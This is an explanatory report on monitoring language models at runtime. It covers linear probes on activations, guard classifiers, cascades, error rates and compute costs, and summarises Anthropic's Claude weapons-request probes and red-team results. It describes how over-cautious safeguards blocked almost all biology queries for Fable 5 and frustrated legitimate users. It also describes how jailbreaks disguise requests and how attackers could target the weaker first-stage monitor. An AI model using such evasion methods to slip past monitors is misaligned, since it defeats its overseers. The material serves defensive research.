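# Runtime monitoring from a language model's own internal signals

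## What a forward pass leaves for a monitor to read

Runtime monitoring means checking an AI system while people are using it. Companies that offer large language models use it to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to catch models that deceive their users or overstep their instructions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the older defence, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training is not robust enough to stand alone. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

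One way to monitor a model is to have a second language model, called a guard classifier, read the conversation and judge it. Another is to read the numbers that the monitored model already computes while producing its answer. This takes far less computation, and some of those numbers may carry information that never appears in the text.

### From token to prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the model over its input, and it produces a probability for each possible next token. To write an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of similar layers, one layer after another.

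To process the last word of "How do I clean up spilled acid", a language model first looks up a list of numbers for "acid". This initial list is the same in every sentence, and in a large model it might hold 8,192 numbers. Each layer then computes a correction and adds it to the list, so the numbers come to depend on the words before "acid" as well. The list after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer (researchers call the running total the residual stream). A model with 80 such layers produces 655,360 of these numbers for every token.

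Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for every token up to and including it. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Finally, it adds up contributions from those tokens in proportion to their weights. For "acid", one such calculation might put a weight of 0.4 on "spilled" and 0.02 on "How". A layer runs dozens of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, and for a prompt of 1,000 tokens each head computes about 500,000 attention weights. A monitor may need extra computation to get these weights, because fast attention software works in small blocks and never stores the whole table.

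The second part is a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's list without reference to the others. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many of these networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). A small router computes one score per expert from the token's activation and sends the token to the experts with the highest scores. The routing choices are a short list of expert numbers for each token at each layer, so they contain much less detail than the activation and take much less space to store.

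After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities. A prediction is confident if one token has a probability of 0.98, and unsure if the probability is spread over hundreds of tokens. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the activation from a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Readings from early layers are rough because training fitted the matrix only to the last layer. Each reading also takes a fair amount of computation, about 2 billion operations for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and activations of 8,192 numbers.

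### The linear probe

No single one of the 8,192 numbers in an activation stands for "harmful". If the information is there, it lies in a combination of them, and a probe is a small classifier that learns which combination. The simplest kind, the linear probe, is one line of arithmetic:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. To compute w·x, the probe multiplies each number in x by the corresponding weight in w and adds up the products. It then adds the constant b, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1. A total of −4 becomes a score of 0.02, 0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes 0.95. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

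To train a probe, researchers collect examples labelled 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, run each through the language model and save the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For a harmful example the penalty is −log(score), which is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and 4.6 for a score of 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the total. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, trained its probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information on bioweapons. Far fewer can be enough, and *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. In that study, subtracting the average harmless activation from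 the average harmful one gave a usable w without an optimiser, though it caught somewhat fewer harmful prompts than an optimised w.

The formula scores one token at a time, so a monitor has to combine thousands of scores to judge a conversation. Averaging them works badly on long inputs. If 20 consecutive tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.052, which looks harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore also tried an exponential moving average, in which the running score at each token is half the new token's score plus half the previous running score. The prompt's score is the highest value the running score reaches. In the same example, the running score climbs to almost 0.9 within a few harmful tokens.

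Designers also choose which layers to read. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer from the middle of the model, whereas in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) join the activations of all layers into one long vector x.

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be harm. Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts came from a collection in which every prompt ends with a full stop, and most of the harmless prompts had none, so a classifier using only punctuation would have been almost perfect. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before training, but subtler cues are harder to remove. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in one independent set, all of which sounded harmful. There is also no single "harm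 direction". On the same models, Llorente-Saguer fitted two directions that differed mainly in whether they used the maximum over all the prompt's tokens or only the last token. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well, although they were about 73 degrees apart, not far from perpendicular.

### Guard classifiers and the measures of error

A guard classifier works on the text alone. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) lists the best-known open ones, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, as language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that generate their verdict as text. A guard classifier's score can be the probability it assigns to a word such as "harmful" as the next token. Alarming words can trigger guard classifiers too, even in a harmless question such as "how do I kill a Python process".

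Both kinds of monitor produce a score and flag an exchange (a user's request together with the model's answer) when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a monitor that flags every exchange has a recall of 100%, so a recall figure means very little without a false positive rate.

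Developers often fix the false positive rate first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their thresholds so that a monitor would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Kramár and colleagues instead picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* finds that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and recommends that developers recalibrate probes on their own traffic.

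Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it can mislead badly about how well they would work in use. For example, a monitor might score 5% of harmless exchanges (chemistry homework, say) above every harmful one, and the other 95% below every harmful one. Its AUROC would be 0.95, yet it would catch nothing at any threshold with a false positive rate under 5%. Real monitors show a milder form of this problem. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, ShieldGemma, with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 but a recall of only 30% at a 1% false positive rate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues addressed this by computing the area under the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale,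 between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, which gives the low rates much more weight.

### Why most flags are false

Even a 1% false positive rate is far too high for a large service, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
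|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The monitor raises about 10,090 flags, of which 90 (0.9%) are correct. Perfect recall would add only ten correct flags and leave the same 10,000 wrong ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one in 111,000 harmless exchanges.

This is hard to see in laboratory tests, because they tend to use similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples. On 1,000 of each, the same monitor would flag 900 harmful exchanges and one harmless one, so nearly all its flags would be correct.

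The effect of false flags depends on what the service does after a flag. If it refuses to answer, it wrongly refuses 10,000 exchanges a day, which is irritating but affects only one exchange in a thousand. If a person spends two minutes reading each flagged exchange, the service needs about 42 people working eight-hour days. If a flag triggers a second, more careful automatic check, the added burden can be small.

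### Counting operations

As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this estimate plus a term that grows with the length of the text. A guard classifier with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. A linear probe on an activation of 8,192 numbers does about one multiplication and one addition per number, so it needs about 16,000 operations, roughly a millionth as many.

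Reading more layers takes more compute, but a probe still needs far less than a guard classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation, which takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small guard classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion. The gap widens on long inputs. On a text of 100,000 tokens, the extra length adds about 26 billion operations per token for a guard with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. This more than doubles the guard's compute per token, while the linear probe's stays the same.

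All of this counts only the computation that a monitor adds to what the monitored model already does. A probe adds little because the model has already produced the activation it uses. Running the probe separately, on stored text for example, would also require running the model's forward pass. Customers who reach a model only through a company's interface don't get the activations, so in practice probes are a tool for whoever runs the model.

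### Why operations are not delay

Using a million times fewer operations does not make a monitor a million times faster, because speed also depends on memory. Ma and Patterson divide a language model's work into two phases. When the model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens at once, and arithmetic often limits its speed. When it generates an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters from memory for each, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

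When a model generates text for one user, reading its parameters from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100 chip can read about 2,000 gigabytes a second from memory and perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, so each token takes about 8 milliseconds of reading and 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a system for modelling such hardware, gives a matching result for an 8-billion-parameter model: 10% more memory bandwidth cuts the delay by 8.8%, while 10% more arithmetic speed doesn't reduce it. Companies serve many users at once because this spreads the reading over all of them. When the same model processes a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic alone takes at least 50 milliseconds, so the operation count is a fair guide to the delay.

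A probe has small fixed delays that the operation count leaves out, such as starting the calculation and moving the result to where the software uses it. Llorente-Saguer measured about 4 milliseconds for a probe that shared the monitored model's forward pass and 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate guard classifiers, on different graphics cards. The probe was usefully faster, but by far less than a factor of a million.

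Delay also depends on whether the monitor and the model can run at the same time. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) models the time with a guard classifier as the model's time plus the guard's, and the time with a probe as the longer of the two, since the probe runs during generation. Its probes took under 1 millisecond, compared with 50 to 500 for typical generation. Adding the times can overstate a guard's delay. As Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out, a small guard can read a request in parallel with the main model and need not delay the first token of the answer, though this requires more hardware. A safeguard that works during generation can also add delay. *ADTGuard* (2026), a safeguard for streamed answers, lengthened total response time by about 12% in its own tests. With prompts of 1,000 tokens, the first token arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104, because the measurement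 included the first risk decision.

### Cascades

Since a probe costs almost nothing and a guard classifier is often more accurate, the natural step is to chain them. In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a dearer monitor. OpenAI, for one, describes a system with activation probes as its first layer and a model-based reviewer as the next in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost per exchange as:

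cost = cost of stage one + (share passed on × cost of stage two)

Strictly, the share is of harmless exchanges only, but these make up nearly all traffic. Suppose stage two uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. If stage one is a guard classifier that uses a third as much and passes on 10% of exchanges, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange, less than half the compute needed to run stage two on everything. Stage one accounts for about 77% of the 0.43 units. Replacing it with a probe, which uses almost no compute, reduces the total to about 0.10 units, and any further saving has to come from passing on fewer exchanges.

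A cascade can also reduce false flags without lowering recall. In the service with 10 million exchanges, a probe with a threshold low enough to give 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would pass about 500,000 harmless exchanges and 95 harmful ones to the guard classifier. If the guard then flags 1% of those harmless exchanges and 95% of the harmful ones, the result is 5,000 false flags and 90 correct ones. That is half the false flags of the earlier example for the same recall, and the guard runs on only 5% of the traffic. This calculation is somewhat optimistic, because the guard may well wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges as the probe.

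The recall of a simple cascade can never exceed that of its first stage, because the guard receives only the inputs that the probe flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues worry that an attacker therefore needs only to find a wording that the weaker first-stage monitor scores as safe. Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. It treats inputs that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. This avoids calls to the language model on obvious attacks, but does not help against an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

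### Requests and answers

A monitor can check the request, the answer or both. Checking a request is simpler because the whole text is available from the start and one decision is enough, which can be made before the model starts writing. Kramár and colleagues consider only requests in their work on Gemini, Google's model. Requests also make up most of the tokens that a service processes, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, so savings there matter most.

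Some harm shows only in the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose monitors guard Anthropic's model Claude, describe attackers who scatter fragments of a forbidden question across a piece of computer code and ask the model to assemble it. Others have the model answer in a private code that makes no sense without the request. A monitor here has to follow the answer as the model generates it, with the request in view, and stop it partway if the score rises too high. A probe suits this well because each new token produces a new activation. A guard classifier can also do this by reading the answer in batches of tokens, but it always lags by at least one forward pass.

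Scoring an answer at every token raises the chance of a false alarm, because one high score is enough to cut the answer off. If each token of a harmless answer had a 0.01% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token answer would have a 9.5% chance of triggering the monitor. Neighbouring tokens tend to score alike, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above the rate for a single token. The moving average also helps by damping isolated spikes. If each new token has a weight of one half, a single token scoring 0.95 among neighbours scoring 0.05 raises the running score only to 0.5, and a smaller weight would damp the spike further. The monitor has to store only the running score between tokens.

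## Probes in Claude against weapons requests

Anthropic first protected its Claude models with guard classifiers, and about a year later it moved most of the screening to a probe. The main concern was requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude is trained to refuse these, but attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get an answer anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A jailbreak that works on only one question in five would be of little use, because making a weapon takes many steps and an amateur can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

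The system had two guard classifiers, one that checked the request and one that checked the answer as Claude generated it. Their training data came from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each topic, and these were then translated, paraphrased or disguised with known jailbreak techniques. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the list and generate new data.

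By the researchers' estimate, about 183 active paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype. No submitted attack got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A second version, with smaller classifiers and better training data, was practical. It blocked 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, whereas Claude's training alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%. The evidence for this version's robustness was weaker because the human testers had attacked only the prototype.

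### Reusing Claude's own computation

A guard classifier works out the meaning of a text from scratch, even though Claude has already done so. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several ways to avoid this duplication. They monitored only requests, partly so that Claude and the monitor would read exactly the same text. Claude 3.5 models wrote the roughly 70,000 training prompts.

The study compared three linear probes:

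- The mean probe averages the activations of all the tokens in a prompt and scores the average. Training is cheap because each prompt becomes a single list of numbers, but the average hides short harmful passages.
- The moving-average probe uses the same trained weights but applies them to each token in turn, and then takes the peak of the running score. Single tokens vary much more than averages do, so the researchers had to penalise large weights heavily in training, a hundred times as heavily as for the suffix probe.
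- The suffix probe relies on a fixed question added to the end of the prompt, which asks whether the conversation contains harmful biological information. The wording stops just where the verdict would come next. The probe reads the activation of the last token, into which Claude's attention layers have by then gathered whatever bears on the question. The price is that Claude has to process the extra tokens.

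For a fourth monitor, the researchers copied Claude's final layer and, instead of training a probe, trained the copy to complete the same added question with "harmful" or "not". The monitor shares all earlier layers with Claude, so it adds about one layer of computation, plus the processing of the question. The original layer doesn't change, so this training can't damage Claude's ordinary answers.

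The yardstick was a set of guard classifiers in four sizes, needing 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the main model's computation.

| Monitor | Added computation | Detection compared with the guard classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | worse than the 0.6% guard |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% guards |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between the 2% and 9% guards |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about equal to the 25% guard |

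Anthropic keeps Claude's architecture secret, so the compute overheads given for the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative. Counting operations would put a linear probe's overhead far below 0.1%.

The test set was harder than the training data. About 4,000 of its harmful prompts were dangerous questions in disguise, some disguised in ways that were absent from training. Another 2,500 came from people who tested the prototype and had drawn a harmful answer. Some of the harmless prompts were chosen because they sound harmful, so false positive rates would be lower on ordinary traffic.

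The moving-average probe did about as well as the suffix probe and needed no extra tokens. The retrained layer did better than both, and retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement. Oddly, the retrained layer fitted the training data much worse than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suspect it kept up on the test because the large model's activations carry over better to unfamiliar inputs. That would matter a great deal against attackers, who look for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

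The researchers also used each monitor as a first stage before a classifier as large as the main model. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, compute fell by more than 90% without a significant loss of detection. When they limited total compute to under 5% of the large classifier's, the moving-average probe was the best first stage. Some pairs did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage cleared many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones.

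However, nobody had yet attacked the probes directly. The testers whose prompts ended up in the test set had been attacking different models with different monitors, and did not know about the probes. Someone trying to fool a probe might succeed more often, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues thought probes might be more vulnerable than guard classifiers, partly because a probe sits inside the model under attack. The comparison may also have slightly favored the probes, because the researchers trained each small guard classifier on data in proportion to its size, and more training would probably have improved it.

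### Judging the whole exchange

Further attacks on the original pair of classifiers exposed another weakness. Neither classifier processed the whole exchange, so questions scattered through harmless text got past the first, and answers in a private code got past the second. Such disguises also make the model less capable. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

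The remedy was a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. It needed no new training method, since the existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per query, but it used 50% more computation than the pair it replaced because a larger model also read the answers.

The researchers cut the computation by a factor of 5.4 with a cascade of two newer guard classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. A more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut it by a factor of 3 by itself, so the cascade contributed less than a factor of 2. Most of the remaining computation was in the first stage, which a probe could replace.

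### Training a probe to follow an answer

The 2025 probes classified each finished request once. A probe that monitors an answer has to classify it at every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways to address this mismatch.

The first change was to average the probe's totals, z = w·x + b, over a sliding window of the last 16 tokens before applying the sigmoid. Suppose every token in a harmless answer has a total of −4, except for one with +6. Alone, that token would score 0.998 and set off almost any alarm. Averaging it with the 15 tokens before it gives (15 × −4 + 6)/16 = −3.4, which is a score of 0.03. The table compares this with a passage where every token has a total of only +3.

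| Contents of the 16-token window | Average total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 harmless tokens at −4 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| 15 harmless tokens and one stray token at +6 | −3.4 | 0.03 |
| 12 harmless tokens and 4 harmful ones at +3 | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| 8 harmless tokens and 8 harmful ones at +3 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 6 harmless tokens and 10 harmful ones at +3 | +0.4 | 0.59 |
| 16 harmful tokens at +3 | +3.0 | 0.95 |

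The stray token would need a total of +60 to bring the average up to zero. Sustained harm still triggers the monitor, but with a delay. With a threshold of 0.5, this monitor would stop the answer at the tenth harmful token. A longer window would suppress more noise but react more slowly. In the researchers' tests, a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it needs less storage.

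The second change concerns the opening of an exchange. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, with a greeting or an ordinary chemistry question. If two exchanges had the same opening but only one later turned harmful, and training applied each exchange's label to all its tokens, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a score of 0.5, the best compromise between labels of 1 and 0. A live monitor using this probe would then give even harmless conversations elevated scores from the first line.

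The solution was to weight the penalty at each token by how harmful the probe currently judges that point to be:

weight at token t = e^(z_t/τ) / (sum of e^(z/τ) over all tokens)

Here z_t is the averaged total at token t. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest totals, and the researchers set it to 1. The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the ordinary cross-entropy penalties.

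Take an exchange with only three points to score, whose totals are −4, −4 and +3. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the label is "harmful", the two low scores at the start are wrong according to the label and carry a penalty of 4.0 each, while the high score at the end has a penalty of only 0.05. The two ways of combining them give very different losses:

| True label of the exchange | Plain average of the penalties | Weighted loss |
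|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The weighted loss gives almost no penalty for a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. It triples the penalty for a single confident false alarm, which suits a monitor that cuts off an answer after one alarm. A weight based on how extreme the total is in either direction wouldn't work, because it would penalize confident low scores on the harmless opening.

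The researchers trained such a probe on the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. A large guard classifier supplied the labels as probabilities, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Training on more than a quarter of the available exchanges didn't help. They then tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by human attackers whose work wasn't used in training. An attack counted as successful if Claude's answer contained harmful detail and the monitor never flagged the exchange. With every monitor set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which did better than the smaller guard classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one. More attacks succeeded when the researchers left out either the averaging or the weighting, or when the probe read fewer layers.

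The probe's recall could be lower than 98.6%, because the 1.4% leaves out attacks that the probe missed but that failed anyway because the answer contained nothing useful. The 1.4% may also be too low because an attack counted as blocked even if the flag came after some of the harmful text. The researchers cut off the test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, which leaves out the very long inputs on which Google's researchers found that probes can fail. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard classifiers did. Setting the threshold on general chat hides these false alarms, which mainly affect chemists and biologists.

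### Two monitors that make different mistakes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also tested several pairs of monitors, taking a weighted average of each pair's scores. The probe combined with the larger guard classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two guard classifiers was only slightly better than using the better one. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which usually makes results look too good, but an equal average worked almost as well.

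Averaging the two monitors' scores helps to the extent that they misjudge different exchanges. Suppose that harmless exchanges score 0 on average on each monitor and harmful ones score 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% needs a threshold of 3.09 and catches 82% of harmful exchanges. If the two monitors' errors are unrelated, a harmless exchange that scores high on one will usually score low on the other. Few harmless exchanges then have a high average, so the threshold can drop to 2.19 without causing more false positives, and the pair catches 99.5% of harmful exchanges. At the same false positive rate, the pair catches 94% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 82% if they always make the same errors.

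The actual monitors are consistent with this. The two guard classifiers' rankings of the attack exchanges agreed more with each other than the probe's ranking agreed with the larger guard classifier's, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. The measurement doesn't show why, but a plausible reason is that the monitors are built differently. Both guard classifiers are small language models that read the text and were fine-tuned for this one task, so they may well misclassify the same wording. The probe is a much simpler classifier that computes a weighted sum, but its inputs are the activations of a larger model, which has to decode a disguised request to answer it. The probe may therefore catch a request hidden in a riddle that a small model can't solve, but miss distinctions that a weighted sum can't express.

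Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, goes further and describes probes as harder to fool, on the grounds that attackers can manipulate Claude's output much more easily than its internal representations. The 2025 study raised the opposite concern, that a probe might be more exposed because it is part of the model under attack. The published tests don't settle whether probes are harder to fool, because human attackers worked against the whole system, in which a guard classifier backed up the probe, and the test of the probe alone used attacks people had written against other monitors.

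In the production system, a probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is generating the answer. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a guard classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final total is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives +2 and the guard classifier −4, for example, the result is −0.7, a score of 0.33, and at a threshold of 0.5 the answer would continue. If the guard gives −1 instead, the result is +0.65, a score of 0.66, and the answer stops even though the guard's output alone indicated harmless. The probe's output is thus used twice, first to decide whether to consult the guard and then to calculate the final score.

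### What the system cost and how often it failed

For a month from December 1, 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the guard classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. Testers also attacked it about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare it with the three earlier designs. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

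| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

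The saving in computation is the clearest result. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade of two guards. The factor of 8 matches the cascade formula. The probe takes almost no computation and passes on only 5.5% of exchanges, so the total falls from 0.43 times the computation of the second-stage guard to about 0.055 times. Only this factor of 8 is due to the probe. The rest of the 40-fold saving came from the newer guard classifier and from using a cascade at all. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% of that for Claude Opus 4. The first system added 23.7%, but that was measured against a different model, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, though the drop is far too large for that to matter much.

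The design could use even less compute. On the stored attack data, a probe backed by the same guard matched the guard's robustness with a hundredth of its compute, which means the guard checked only about 1% of exchanges. In the production test, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the guard, more than five times as much. The higher rate is sensible because the probe's misses limit the recall of the whole cascade. The guard's check also delays only that 5.5% of traffic.

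Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of live traffic under the later version of Anthropic's two-classifier design to 0.05% under the probe system. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it starts from 0.38%, the rate for an earlier version of that design on the 5,000 conversations in the 2025 study. The probe system refused about 14 more exchanges per 100,000 than the cascade of two guards. These rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences may mean little. Nearly all of these refusals were presumably false alarms. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, which would require knowing how many harmful exchanges the month's traffic contained.

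The vulnerability rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as weak as the cascade of two guards, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the original system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the original, which is fair evidence that judging the whole exchange helped. The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is much weaker. The test does support the conclusion that replacing the first guard with a probe saved a great deal of computation without any visible loss of robustness.

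Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving testers sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which counts in favour of the newer systems. The one successful attack on the final system took 30 hours to develop, and no attack produced answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's. No attack in the reward programme had done so against the cascade of two guards either, but experts outside the programme, working with automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for it.

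### Probes in current Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes a probe used in a current model to guard against cyberattacks. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone. The probe reads Fable's activations on all traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The outputs of the probe and the language model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. This probe has a simpler task than the one for weapons requests because it only has to recognise a subject, and the second stage can assess harm. Anthropic gave extra weight in the training data to long tasks that the model carries out alone, which it considers most likely to allow widespread abuse. On biology, the card reports that Fable 5.1 has the same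 safeguards as Fable 5.

The consequences of a flag have become milder. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a user with a harmless question usually still gets an answer. On cybersecurity tests, the safeguards were triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has used this room to accept many more false alarms. Its account of Fable's safeguards describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, and which Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, which Anthropic expected to frustrate legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards as a whole triggered in under 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with the previous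 winter's rate of 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each session had 20 exchanges and flags fell on them at random, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of exchanges, five times the earlier rate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces that the newest version of Fable still has strong protections for both cybersecurity and biology, and that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

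A monitor can't catch traffic that bypasses it, however high its recall. While testers were attacking the first prototype, a software error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content, which made one attack look at first like a universal jailbreak. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers had not run on the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

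Human testing, the main evidence for all four systems, may also understate what a determined attacker can do. The October 19, 2026 update of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated attack system with the best human entries in that year's reward programme for breaking its bioweapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, the automated system beat the best human entries in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the programme. The roadmap does not identify which of the three generations included a probe, so the result can't be attributed to a weakness in probes or in guard classifiers. Still, it makes 1,736 hours of human effort without a universal jailbreak less reassuring than when Anthropic ran that test.

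## Probes in Gemini against cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on probes to catch people who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic cut off its test exchanges for the Claude probe at 20,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several codebases. The researchers found that a simple probe misses almost every harmful request buried in a prompt that long. Much of their study concerns how to combine the scores of a million tokens into one verdict.

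### Why cyberattack requests are hard to recognise

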